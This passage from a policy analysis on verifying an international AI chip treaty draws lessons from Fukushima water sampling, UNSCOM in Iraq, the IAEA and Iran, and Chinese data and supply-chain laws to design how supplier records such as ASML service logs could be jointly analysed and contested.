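On 29 June 2025, twelve days after the June visit, China's customs authority lifted the nationwide ban. The English text of its announcement in *China Customs* (2025) says that the international monitoring and "China's independent sampling and testing" had so far shown no abnormalities. The June samples can hardly have played a part, because the IAEA didn't report on them until April 2026. The authority must have relied on earlier results, and perhaps on Chinese measurements that it never published. The next day, the foreign ministry said the decision rested on "scientific evidence" (Zhao, 2025, *China resumes conditional import of seafood from Japan*).

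The reopening was partial. Exporters had to register again, and Japan's embassy in Beijing lists tests for caesium and iodine on every shipment, plus strontium-90 and tritium before the first one. China kept barring seafood from ten prefectures. The list includes four with no coast (Gunma, Tochigi, Saitama and Nagano) because it dates from restrictions that followed the 2011 accident and has little to do with the discharge.

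On 7 November 2025, the day Takaichi made her remark about Taiwan, the Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, was still describing the trade in Japanese aquatic products as open under supervision. She said China would impose restrictions at once if it identified any risk, according to CCTV+'s *China-FM Briefing/Japan/Aquatic Products* (2025).

Twelve days later the Japanese broadcaster NHK asked her why China had told Japan that it would suspend seafood imports again. In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on November 19, 2025* (2025), she first said that Japan had failed to provide technical materials it had promised, then that Takaichi's remarks had outraged the Chinese public and that, as things stood, "there will be no market" for Japanese seafood even if it entered China. She didn't mention radiation or any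 result from the plant.

The next day, NHK asked whether China would reopen the trade if Japan handed over the materials, which was a good test of the two explanations. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on November 20, 2025* (2025), Mao said that Chinese authorities would make science-based assessments, and then repeated that there would be no market. She could have said yes if the missing documents had been the main obstacle.

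China also imposed the second ban differently. In 2023 its customs authority published an order with its legal grounds. In 2025 China notified Tokyo that it would stop accepting import applications, according to a reporter's question in the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Press Conference by Foreign Minister MOTEGI Toshimitsu* (2025). China doesn't seem to have published an order that time, so Japan had no stated scientific ground to contest.

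### Chinese scientists kept coming

On 5 December 2025, about two weeks after the suspension, Chinese experts were again taking samples of diluted water at Fukushima (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Additional Measures under the IAEA framework*, 2025). They returned in 2026, most recently in July on the tenth mission (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Additional Measures under the IAEA Framework*, 2026). Neither side ended the joint sampling during these months, although Beijing was refusing talks between the two governments and Japan could have answered the trade ban by keeping the Chinese scientists out.

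In April 2026 the IAEA reported on undiluted water from June 2025, which laboratories in Belgium, China, Russia, South Korea and Switzerland had analysed. It found their results consistent with its 2023 conclusions, according to *Publication of the Report on the Analytical Results of the Additional Measures* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. A report on seafood from a Fukushima port reached the same conclusion on 27 November 2026, according to AiSeek's *IAEA Publishes Additional Monitoring Results for ALPS-Treated Water in February 2026* (2026), an automated news summary.

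China's trade policy therefore changed independently of its stated view of the data. In July 2023 a senior Chinese official said the authenticity of the data was unproven. By June 2025, after Chinese scientists had taken their own samples, the customs authority said it had found nothing abnormal. It doesn't appear to have withdrawn that statement since, even when a claim of contamination would have been convenient. Trade reopened while relations with Tokyo were improving and closed again within two weeks of those relations collapsing.

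Relations and access improved over the same months as the first change, so Beijing may have wanted to end the ban anyway and used the sampling as a respectable reason. The evidence from November 2025 makes this a little less likely. If Chinese statements about the data had simply followed the politics, they should have turned hostile again then, but they didn't. But the customs authority's statement covers only results "to date", and Beijing has never publicly endorsed the IAEA's 2023 report.

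Chinese state media have conceded less than the customs authority did. Xinhua's *Opposition remains on 3rd anniversary of Japan's ocean discharge of nuclear wastewater* (2026) still uses the term "nuclear-contaminated wastewater" and reports Japanese fishermen's objections, but it doesn't mention that Chinese scientists have tested the water or what they found. A Chinese reader could easily have missed the customs authority's change.

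### Precaution or pressure

The case for taking the 2023 ban at face value is stronger than its critics allow. The discharge came from the site of one of the two worst nuclear accidents in history, it would last for decades, and Japan itself said that most of the stored water still needed more filtering. JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association, noted in 2024 that Russia, South Korea and Taiwan also had restrictions on Japanese marine products a year into the discharge. Taiwan, at least, was very unlikely to be following Beijing's lead. In 2019 the WTO's appeal judges overturned a ruling against South Korea's restrictions, partly because the original panel had focused too narrowly on the radiation measured in the food and not enough on conditions in Japan. A government can therefore believe the measurements and still have a reasonable basis for caution about the future.

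China also acted roughly as a cautious regulator would. It called the measures temporary, asked for better evidence, and relaxed them after it received that evidence.

But the ban was much broader than the risk, covering seafood from the whole country, including waters hundreds of kilometres from Fukushima. According to Japan, China's Qinshan nuclear plant released 143 trillion becquerels of tritium in 2020, more than six times Fukushima's yearly cap. China replies that water from a normal reactor has never touched melted fuel. That is a fair point about other radioactive substances, but not about tritium.

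Hong Kong barred products from the ten prefectures but not from the rest of Japan. Between August 2023 and October 2025, it tested 113,324 samples of Japanese seafood, seaweed and sea salt, and all of them passed, according to the Hong Kong government (2025). Because of the partial ban, the tests show little about fish caught near the plant, but they do show that seafood from the rest of Japan was safe. Beijing could read the results every day while it was banning that seafood.

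Japanese critics see the episode as coercion. *15 years on*, a Jiji Press article in The Nation, quotes a manager at a Japanese food company in China who calls seafood a "political diplomatic card" with no scientific basis. He has a commercial grievance, but the article also cites Chinese trade pressure on Australia, Canada and Norway, and notes that Beijing usually lifts such restrictions after the other country changes government. Political pressure would explain the events of November 2025 far better than food safety does.

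Each reading is probably right for a different date. The 2023 ban came from both real caution and anger that Japan had made its decision without its neighbours' consent. The 2025 suspension was political pressure over Taiwan, though China also complained about paperwork. Joint sampling could reduce China's caution, but it was irrelevant to the Taiwan dispute.

As of late 2026, the second suspension still appears to be in force. TEPCO finished the 25th release on 13 November, according to *TEPCO Completes 7th Treated Water Release for FY 2026* (2026), and official surveys continue to find tritium levels in seawater and fish well below safety standards.

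### How good the checks are

Chinese acceptance of the data would mean more if the sampling could catch determined falsification. Six of the ten missions took water inside the plant. If TEPCO had falsified one batch in ten at random, six random samples would have had a 47 percent chance of including a false one. But TEPCO knows in advance which batch the visitors will sample. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Additional Measures under the IAEA framework* (2026), for example, announced the seawater mission of February 2026 a week ahead. The visits are therefore a good test of TEPCO's measurement accuracy, but weaker evidence that it reports honestly when no visitors are present.

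The IAEA's checks cover some of that gap. Its task force cites prompt on-site verification of tritium before and during discharges, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA backs Fukushima discharge*. China can also send its own ships to sample the open ocean, where a large fraud would eventually show up, but it has no comparable way to check an American data centre.

Water is also easier to check than a chipmaker's records. Scientists in Xiamen and Monaco can each measure their own sample, and their errors will be largely independent. If an inspectorate sent TSMC's production log to ten national laboratories, all ten would be reading the same file, so their agreement would not show that the log was accurate. Chips and machines are more like the water samples, because experts can count and examine them.

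The Fukushima procedure has also been slow. In the four exercises whose dates are known, publication came seven to fourteen months after sampling. That delay didn't matter much for a discharge that will last decades, but a hidden cluster of a thousand H100s could exceed the MIRI draft's limit within two weeks.

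## What would joint analysis and a right of rebuttal have to include?

At Fukushima, Chinese scientists filled their own sample bottles, and Chinese officials stopped calling the data unproven. Two older disputes went less well because of who could see the evidence. In Iraq, American intelligence agencies used the UN inspectors' equipment for their own purposes. In Iran's case, the states that supplied documents to the IAEA wouldn't let it give Iran copies. An inspectorate that took in ASML's or TSMC's records could repeat either mistake, by letting intelligence agencies exploit its access or by being unable to give China copies.

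### Iraq: the inspectors' equipment

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Its cameras eventually covered more than 300 sites. Inspectors at first drove out to collect the tapes, but from March 1996, with Iraq's consent, radio relays sent the pictures to Baghdad. According to Gellman (1999), a Washington Post report based on anonymous officials and classified documents, the American technicians who installed the relays were intelligence operatives who hid antennas in them to pick up microwave traffic between Iraqi commanders and their troops. Most of that traffic had nothing to do with banned weapons. The intelligence agencies told UNSCOM's American deputy chairman, so that headquarters staff wouldn't get in the way, but they didn't tell its chairman.

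The officials had considered the risk of discrediting international inspections and decided to take it. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM when the relays were installed, doubted the story because Iraqi technicians regularly took the stations apart and should have found an extra antenna. If Gellman's sources are right, letting the host country open the equipment is not enough protection.

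UNSCOM did know about a separate operation, in which the United States intercepted the coded radio traffic of Iraq's security services at the commission's request. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* describes how Washington gave UNSCOM the parts about weapons and kept the rest. Press reports at the time said the material also helped Washington choose targets for the December 1998 air strikes.

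Iraq had already stopped the inspections that August and the camera monitoring in October, before the spying stories came out, but the stories made it harder to send inspectors back. Crossette (1999), in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*, found that UN officials and diplomats doubted the system would survive. Springer reports in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that a UN panel then recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, in place of experts on loan from governments. The commission that replaced UNSCOM put its inspectors on UN contracts, and its head, Hans Blix, insisted that intelligence should flow to the inspectors and never back.

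UNSCOM also ran into trouble because it alone held its evidence. Its former chairman Richard Butler accused Russia, China and France of hinting that inspectors might have put nerve agent on Iraqi warheads themselves, after UNSCOM left test samples in its Baghdad laboratory (Jamestown Foundation's *Former UNSCOM Chairman Hits Back at Moscow, UN Leadership*). That would have been harder to suggest if chemists from several countries had each kept a sealed portion of every sample.

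The Iraqi case gives China a reason to object even to accurate records. A list of the Chinese plants with working immersion machines would help Washington decide which companies to sanction, even if the list revealed no breach.

### Iran: documents on a screen

In 2008 the IAEA was questioning Iran about documents that described work on a uranium compound, high explosives and a missile warhead. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) records that Iran answered with a 117-page presentation. Iran confirmed some of the information and called the rest "forged" or "fabricated". It also complained that it had seen the documents only in electronic form and had no copies it could use to prove its case.

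ElBaradei (2008), in *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board*, said that the agency had received much of the material only electronically and had no authority to give Iran copies. Without originals, the agency could not test the paper or ink of that material. It relied on the fact that the material seemed to come from several sources over several years and was generally consistent. That is a good argument if the sources really were separate, but Iran couldn't check whether they were.

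Washington may have had a serious reason for the secrecy. Common Dreams (2008) cites one unnamed American source who said Iranian security could have identified who wrote some handwritten notes from a copy. According to International Business Times' *Iran dismisses bomb studies intelligence as forged*, Iran's ambassador used the refusal against Washington, writing to the agency that the United States had handed over no originals because it had none.

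The IAEA sensibly asked Iran to say which parts of the documents were correct and which were invented, and offered to discuss ways of protecting Iran's missile secrets. Iran had seen enough on the screen to answer. In 2015 the agency concluded that Iran had carried out a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear bomb before the end of 2003, so Tehran's blanket denial was wrong. Iran's complaint about procedure was still fair, and ElBaradei, in another statement to the board, had called on the states concerned to let the agency share the documents.

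An inspectorate can do much more with a document it is free to examine. In early 2003 the United States gave the IAEA copies of letters that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger, and within weeks the agency told the Security Council that they were not authentic. An archive also helps. Former inspectors recall in SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors* that when an American analyst suspected Iraq of buying aluminium tubes for uranium centrifuges, UN inspectors had already investigated identical tubes in the 1990s. Neither rebuttal prevented the invasion, but rejecting an American claim is probably the most convincing way for an inspectorate to show Beijing that it is independent.

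### How existing treaties hear the accused

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets a state that doubts another's compliance ask the convention's Executive Council to get an explanation. The Council forwards the question within 24 hours, and the accused state has ten days to answer. If the answer is inadequate, the Council can have a group of experts examine all the available data. If the doubt is not resolved within 60 days, the state that asked can request a special session of all member states. It can also demand a surprise inspection at any stage.

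The clarification rules don't require the accuser to show its evidence. Only a request for an inspection must contain "all appropriate information" behind the concern. An accused state may therefore have to respond within ten days without having seen the evidence.

The ten-day limit makes a state reply, but the reply may not answer the question. In October 2021, 45 members used the procedure to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny, and Russia responded largely with questions of its own.

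Under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives the agency wider access in states that accept it, inspectors can ask to visit a site to resolve a "question" or an "inconsistency", such as a mismatch between a state's declaration and other information. They must let the state explain before they ask for access, unless waiting would defeat the purpose of the visit, and in every case before they draw any conclusion.

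The protocol doesn't settle what the state gets to see. The IAEA (2009) said publicly that it shares outside information with the country concerned "to the extent possible". It also said that it had described to its board all the information that it had corroborated and that the providers had authorised it to share with Iran. A provider could therefore keep material from the accused state. The agency conceded that it has limited means of its own to verify such information.

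*Article XI Dispute Resolution*, part of If Anyone Builds It's notes to MIRI's draft treaty, applies the chemical weapons procedure to AI but cuts the time for a reply to five days, and notes that even five days may be too long.

### Seven steps for supplier records

A procedure for chip records could combine parts of each of these systems. The table lists the procedure's steps alongside the ways a second source can fail to be independent.

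| Step | What it repairs | What it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standing reports on every party | Selective reporting | One threat could silence several suppliers |
| Raw records lodged when made | Copying an American claim; distortion by a go-between | Entries that were false from the start |
| Disclosure to the accused | Copied errors that only the accused would notice | Evidence that its owner won't release |
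| Joint analysis | A shared motive for reading records one way | Everyone is reading the same file |
| Deadline for reply | No failure of independence; it stops silence from blocking a finding | Replies that say nothing |
| Corroboration by other means | Two reports with a single origin | Pressure on all the suppliers at once |
| Published finding with dissents | Bias in the inspectorate itself | Governments that ignore it |

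Under the first step, ASML, Tokyo Electron, TSMC and the others would file the same form every quarter for every customer in every member state, including American customers. Regular filing would also show what is normal, which a single tip cannot. If machines drop out of ASML's service log at one plant in ten every year, a gap at a Chinese plant means much less than if gaps were rare.

Routine data could also start an inquiry without an accuser. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied 33 arms control treaties. They propose automatic triggers for inspections under an AI treaty, because states tend not to demand inspections of a violator backed by a great power. A supplier's rule might require a query about any immersion machine that has had no service entry for 180 days, whether it is in Arizona or Shanghai.

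A company could lodge its records without handing them over. It would compute a digital fingerprint for each machine's page in its log, a short code that changes if anyone alters an entry, and send the inspectorate only the codes. In a dispute, it would disclose the relevant pages, and anyone could check whether they still matched their codes. If ASML had lodged a page's code in March, the page couldn't be based on something Washington first said in June. The code can't show that the entry was true in March, but serial numbers would help check it, because the number of machines ASML has built must equal the number it has delivered, scrapped or kept in stock.

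Findings could rest only on evidence that the accused can examine. An intelligence service could still tell inspectors where to look, but some real violations would go unproven because the owner of the decisive evidence would rather keep it secret. China would see the entries about its own plants, with prices and the names of ASML's engineers removed, and nothing about other customers.

Joint analysis is the step most open to abuse. After the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England, Russia proposed a joint investigation with Britain through the chemical weapons organisation. The organisation's Executive Council rejected the proposal in April 2018 by 15 votes to 6, with 17 abstentions. China voted in favour of the proposal. Britain objected that a suspect shouldn't investigate itself. That is a good reason to deny an accused state control of samples or a veto over conclusions,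 but a weak reason to stop its experts from reading a copy of a log. The joint analysis group should therefore have no power to decide. Chinese experts, an ASML engineer to explain the codes, and analysts from countries with little stake in the dispute would write down what they all agreed the records showed, then what they disputed and why.

The useful records for corroboration are those that don't pass through ASML, such as Japanese companies' resist sales. The lasers in immersion machines come from either Cymer, which ASML owns, or the Japanese company Gigaphoton. They need new parts after a certain amount of use, so Gigaphoton's parts sales are a rough check on whether a machine with one of its lasers is running.

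There are precedents for publishing dissents. After a surprise inspection, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the inspectors' report to go to every member, followed by the assessments of the accuser and the accused. At Iran's request, the IAEA issued the country's objections to the 2008 report as an official document, *Communication from Iran to the IAEA* (Permanent Mission of Iran to the IAEA, 2008). Liu Senlin's complaint about the Fukushima report would have been easier to judge if he had written it into the report and said which figures he doubted.

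### Ten machines missing from the log

Suppose China has declared a plant with 40 immersion DUV machines. ASML's quarterly report lists no service visits, spare parts or remote connections for ten of them in the past six months, so it looks as though those ten have left the plant.

It would matter if they had. If each machine prints 4,000 wafer layers a day and a wafer of AI processors needs about 40 immersion layers, ten machines could handle up to 1,000 wafers a day. The cluster in the earlier example needed 20 or 30 wafers' worth of Nvidia's chips. Even if Chinese chips were a third as fast and four in five failed, one day's wafers would be enough to build an equivalent cluster. A hidden plant would also need all the other equipment of a chip factory, however.

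But the log shows only that ASML has stopped receiving data from the machines. Suppose the inspectors think there is a 2 percent chance in a given year that a plant like this diverts machines, and that the log would have a gap at 95 percent of plants that divert machines and 10 percent of honest plants. The gap then raises their estimate to 16 percent, which is enough to justify a question but far too low to justify an accusation. If Washington had been refusing ASML permission to service Chinese plants, half the honest plants might have gaps, and the estimate would rise only to about 4 percent.

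Several explanations fit the silence, and other evidence can tell most of them apart.

| Explanation | Are the machines in the plant? | Resist orders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moved to a hidden plant | No | Fall, unless this plant buys for both |
| A Chinese company now services them | Yes, and running | Unchanged |
| Moved to another declared plant | No, but inspectors can find them there | Fall here, rise there |
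| Taken apart for spares | In pieces | Fall |
| Error in ASML's log | Yes, and running | Unchanged |

Within a day the inspectorate sends China the ten serial numbers, the date of each machine's last service and the log pages, with the fingerprints that ASML lodged at the time. China has ten days to reply. In this example, it replies that seven machines are still in place, maintained by a Chinese firm that the plant hired when ASML's parts became slow to arrive. It says two others have gone to another declared plant and workers have stripped the last one for spares.

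The joint group then goes through the raw log. ASML's engineer finds that the last entry for each of the seven machines records the customer cancelling its service contract. These cancellations explain most of the gap, but the inspectorate never learned of them because the quarterly form had no box for them. Resist orders at the plant are down about 7 percent, roughly what losing three machines out of 40 should cause. Losing all ten would have cut orders by about a quarter.

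Inspectors visit both plants, read the serial numbers on the nine complete machines and look at the remains of the tenth. Someone could have moved a number plate, so they also compare each machine's internal record of its use with the dates in China's reply. Each lens has its own small flaws, which ASML measures before delivery. These would probably reveal a swap, although only ASML could confirm it.

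The finding accounts for all ten machines and reports no hidden plant. It also reports a minor breach, because the owner moved two machines without the notice the agreement required. An American analyst adds a note that nobody can document where those two machines were during five weeks in transit. A Chinese analyst adds a note objecting that ASML should not report on machines it no longer services. The inspectorate publishes both notes.

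China might instead have refused the visit. If an honest government would refuse 20 percent of the time and a cheating one 80 percent, a refusal would raise the suspicion from 16 percent to 44 percent. The inspectorate could then truthfully publish that ten machines were unaccounted for and that China had denied access, but not that China had a secret plant. If inspectors had got in and found ten empty spaces, their finding would not have depended on these probabilities, and China would have had to present the machines.

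### Secrecy, delay and obstruction

Disclosure can expose a spy who supplied a tip, as intelligence agencies will argue, but ASML's log has no secret author. The company's local staff in China are still vulnerable, especially if the authorities decide that one of them has been informing on a customer. Removing their names from the disclosed pages helps. The quarterly filing also helps, because an engineer who fills in a form that China agreed to by treaty isn't informing on a customer.

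A right of reply could also give a guilty state time to hide evidence, though how much this matters depends on the evidence. A plant would probably need months to dismantle ten lithography machines, move them and get them printing again, and a wafer then takes two or three months to pass through the factory, so a ten-day delay would help it little. But workers could load a thousand AI chips onto lorries in a night, so the inspectorate would need to use the Additional Protocol's exception and go in before it asked for an explanation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state may get as little as 12 hours' notice of the inspectors' arrival. The inspectorate could also ask for cameras at the gates while China prepared its reply, and record any refusal.

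An accused state can also obstruct the body, as China did in the sanctions committee on North Korea, where a finding needed consensus. How easily it can do so depends largely on whether an inspection needs votes to go ahead or votes to stop it. Under the test-ban treaty, 22 of the 51 council members can block an inspection by withholding their votes. Under the chemical convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council, or 31 of its 41 members, vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous or abusive, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The Council can also consider making a state that abuses the right pay towards the cost, which would answer part of Beijing's old complaint about abuse.

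Even so, the right remains unused, so good voting rules are not enough. With automatic triggers, no single government would have to take the political risk of moving first. China would probably resist them, since it has pressed for consensus in other forums, but it might accept triggers that led only to a question and left inspections to a vote.

### Who would host and staff it

China says it prefers the UN, which could be involved in different ways. A body that reported to the Security Council could face an American or Chinese veto, like the Russian one that ended the North Korea panel. A separate treaty organisation with a formal link to the UN, like the chemical weapons body, would avoid the veto and could still claim the UN's approval. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also recommend a new organisation modelled on that body, and advise against giving the job to the IAEA. The chemical weapons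 body is in The Hague, which would be an awkward location for an inspectorate that relied on Dutch records. Beijing would find Vienna or Geneva easier to accept, since it already works with inspectors and negotiators in both.

China also has its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it first proposed in 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that it will uphold the UN Charter and promote international cooperation on AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". The UN secretary-general attended the ceremony, but China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as an attempt to shape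 AI governance outside the UN system. The agreement has since reached 38 signatories, according to the Russian website Klerk.ru, which also says that the agreement treats the UN as the central platform.

None of WAICO's published aims includes verification, and its membership would make it hard for Washington to trust. The Business Times' *Waico* notes that no G7 or EU country was among the first 29 signatories. Russia was, and Iran joined in August and calls itself a founding member, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. China has been trying to widen the group. In November its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, publicly invited the United States to join (UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*). The Azerbaijani outlet Zerkalo.az reports a similar approach to the European Commission, which had already joined Pax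 Silica.

Washington would have the same trouble trusting an inspectorate in Shanghai that Beijing has trusting a Dutch report. ASML and TSMC would also be reluctant to deposit anything there. WAICO could be more useful as a source of analysts. Its members include Indonesia, Brazil and Kazakhstan, whose analysts would have no obvious reason to favour the United States. If Beijing sees those countries as friends, Kydd's argument implies that their analysts' signatures on an adverse finding would be especially valuable.

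A third option is to have no international body. In the treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, two-party agreements used mutual inspection 95 percent of the time. The United States and the Soviet Union handled many compliance questions through a private commission set up in 1972, where each could ask the other about an odd-looking radar or a covered missile silo without accusing it in public. Washington and Beijing could do the same with supplier records if each company sent both of them the same file at the same time. But a private commission couldn't persuade other governments, and it would exclude the neutral analysts who make a joint reading worth more than two national ones.

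Joint analysis might still be a good place to start. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. The two governments could try joint analysis on a closed case such as the Sophgo order, since TSMC's records and the dismantled Huawei chip both exist and neither side would have to admit anything new.

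Staffing is the harder problem, because any government can put pressure on its own nationals. The Americans who wired the relays in Iraq were on loan from Washington, so the UN panel wanted inspectors to be UN employees. But a government can still arrest the relatives of an inspector the UN employs. In 2018 China detained Meng Hongwei, the Chinese president of Interpol, on a visit home, and Interpol received his resignation while he was in custody. Governments also use quieter forms of pressure. ElBaradei complained to the IAEA board that some members were breaching the agency's statute by feeding the press false claims about withheld evidence to influence his staff.

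An inspectorate that worked mainly from supplier records would give spies fewer opportunities than UNSCOM did, because inspectors would need only a torch and a camera to count serial numbers and would leave no antennas behind. The greater risk is that an analyst at headquarters could copy the log pages of Chinese plants and pass them to the US Commerce Department. Mixed teams, a record of who opened each page and a reading room with no outside connection would make this harder. Leaving the full logs with the companies would limit what any one person could take.

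The inspectorate would also have to find people who understand the records. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the IAEA and the chemical weapons body at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at the leading AI companies. The gap should be smaller for lithography engineers. But most people who can read an ASML service log have worked for ASML or one of its customers, so each side would have grounds to object to the best-qualified candidates. Under the Additional Protocol, a state can reject individual inspectors, and in 2023 Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced ones. An AI agreement would need to limit how many inspectors each party could reject.

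## Would Chinese law allow the data to be collected and shared?

In the example of the ten missing machines, the inspectorate found an explanation only because ASML's engineer could read service entries from a Chinese plant. ASML keeps its delivery records in the Netherlands, but most of what it learns about a machine after delivery comes from its engineers in China, remote connections and its customers' orders. Beijing has several legal ways to cut off that information, and it added more in 2026.

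### The Data Security Law

The rule that affects a supplier most directly is Article 36 of the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021. It bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without the approval of the Chinese authorities. Regulators can fine a company up to 1 million yuan for a breach. If the consequences are serious, the fine can reach 5 million yuan (about $700,000), the company can lose its business licence, and the responsible staff can be fined up to 500,000 yuan.

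Article 36 covers data stored in China, so it doesn't clearly apply to a log that ASML already holds at its Dutch headquarters. The enforcement arm of the US Commerce Department would count as a foreign law-enforcement body, and Dutch customs probably would too, but an international inspectorate might not. The article also requires Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under China's treaties or on the basis of reciprocity, so an AI agreement could settle the approvals in advance.

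Other rules govern whether the data can leave China. Companies need a security assessment before they export "important data", which roughly means data that could endanger national security if it leaked. Since March 2024, they have not had to treat data as important unless regulators have notified them or publicly announced that it is. ASML's machine logs may therefore leave China lawfully today, but regulators could stop the exports with a single notice.

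### Order 834 on supply chains

China's cabinet, the State Council, approved Order 834, which covers supply chain security, on 13 March 2026, and the premier, Li Qiang, signed it on 31 March, according to the decree's header in a full translation by CISTEC, a Japanese research centre on trade controls. The order took effect on 7 April, when the government published it. Mok's *Provisions on the Security of Industrial and Supply Chains* gives 31 March as the date of both promulgation and effect. The American law firm Steptoe says that Order 834 and its companion, Order 835, appeared together on 7 April. Order 835 bears that date, but the government published it and brought it into force on 13 April.

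Article 13 of Order 834 lets the authorities act against anyone who breaks Chinese laws or other state rules by collecting information about supply chains inside China. In *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*, the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun reads this as an explicit ban on unauthorised audits. Steptoe argues that the article creates no new ban and only refers back to existing laws on data, espionage and national security.

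Steptoe's reading fits the text better, because the article applies only to conduct that already breaks another rule and sets no penalty of its own. Translation may explain part of the disagreement. Geopolitechs' *China Moves to Shield Supply Chains and Formalize Retaliation Powers* summarises the Justice Ministry's explanation as a prohibition on "unauthorized" collection, while CISTEC's version of the same explanation keeps the condition that the collection must break existing law.

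Companies may still become more cautious. Steptoe expects Chinese suppliers to cooperate less with foreign inquiries. Sidley's *China's New Supply Chain Security Regulations* lists production-capacity assessments and facility audits among activities that now need more care, especially if a foreign regulator wants the results. A service log showing how many lithography machines a plant was running would be close to a capacity assessment. But Steptoe says inquiries under a multilateral framework that China has joined are more likely to be acceptable.

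Under Article 14, Chinese ministries can investigate a foreign state or international organisation that breaks international law by discriminating against China's supply chains, or that helps to harm the security of those supply chains. They can also put people and companies that took part, even indirectly, on a countermeasures list. Article 14 would hardly apply to an inspectorate that China had joined and that collected the same form from every member. It would apply much more readily to a reporting scheme that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan set up without China, and ASML could be put on the list for taking part.

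Article 15 covers foreign companies that cut off normal business with Chinese customers. If the MATCH Act made ASML stop repairing machines in China, Article 15 could apply, and China could punish the company for obeying another country's law.

The Commerce Ministry's *商务部公告2026年第24号 公布《产业链供应链安全调查工作办法》* (2026) added a procedure for these investigations on 22 June. Ministry officials can question people, copy documents, hold hearings and visit another country unless that country objects. The party under investigation can present a defence. If it doesn't cooperate, the ministry can decide on the facts it already has. CISTEC worries that the ministry might count a foreign government's objection to a visit as a refusal to cooperate.

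The ministry's powers are similar to those an inspectorate would want. Chinese investigators can draw conclusions from a refusal, so Beijing would find it awkward to argue that nobody may do so.

### Order 835 on foreign jurisdiction

Order 835 deals with foreign governments that apply their laws to conduct outside their territory. According to Xinhua's *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial* (2026), the Justice Ministry considers whether a measure breaks international law, whether the conduct has an appropriate connection to the country regulating it, and whether the measure harms China. Nobody may carry out, or help carry out, a measure the ministry has identified as improper. Chinese citizens and organisations can apply for an exception. In *China’s New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026), Debevoise says it thinks this would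 include the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, so ASML's could apply, but Sidley notes that the procedure is untested.

According to Mondaq's *China’s Counter-Sanctions Measures*, the order covers cross-border investigations, requests for evidence and data disclosure as well as sanctions. If Washington made ASML describe its Chinese customers' machines in exchange for permission to repair them, the ministry could declare that requirement improper. It would have a weaker case against Dutch licensing, because ASML exports from the Netherlands. The order also doesn't mention international organisations. Article 4 allows China and another state to use a treaty or consultation when both claim jurisdiction over the same conduct, which leaves room for an AI agreement.

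It is hard to judge how strictly Beijing will enforce these rules. The Justice Ministry had not identified any foreign measure as improper when Steptoe wrote, and Debevoise notes that China has seldom used its older countermeasures. However, CTILS's *China Upgrades Countermeasure Toolbox* (2026) describes China's first blocking order, which the Commerce Ministry issued on 2 May 2026 under separate 2021 rules. The order forbade compliance with American sanctions on five Chinese companies accused of trading in Iranian oil.

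### What a supplier's staff would risk

The legal risk would fall mainly on ASML's employees in China and would depend on who received their report. Casares-Lauritsen says in *Where Counter-Sanctions Liability Actually Lives* that exposure under China's rules on information flows depends on "who is asking, and for what". The table gives judgements of ASML's position based on the legal texts.

| Recipient | Main legal obstacle | Likely consequence for staff in China |
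| --- | --- | --- |
| Dutch export-control officials | Article 36, if they count as law enforcement | Fines, unless China approved the transfer |
| US Commerce Department | Article 36, and Order 835 if China has declared the American rule improper | Fines, and possibly a ban on leaving China |
| International body without China | Order 834, if Beijing sees the body as discriminatory | Uncertain |
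| International body under a treaty China has ratified | Secrecy and espionage laws, unless the treaty deals with them | Small if staff have immunity |

Secrecy and espionage laws are the most serious risk in every case. Article 111 of China's Criminal Law punishes anyone who illegally gives state secrets or "intelligence" to an organisation outside the country, which would include an international body. The sentence is usually five to ten years in prison, and up to life in the worst cases. The Counter-Espionage Law, which China widened in 2023, also covers documents and data related to national security. Chinese officials would decide what a service log revealed about a plant making AI chips, even if the engineer who wrote it thought it was harmless.

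In March 2023 Chinese police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American due-diligence firm, and detained five local employees, who were held for about two years. The authorities later fined the company about $1.5 million for conducting surveys without approval. Debevoise says the reported reason was Mintz's checks on supply chains for compliance with an American law on forced labour in Xinjiang. These detentions would probably matter more to an engineer asked to report on a Chinese chip plant than any law firm's reading of Article 13.

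### The summons over Nvidia's H20

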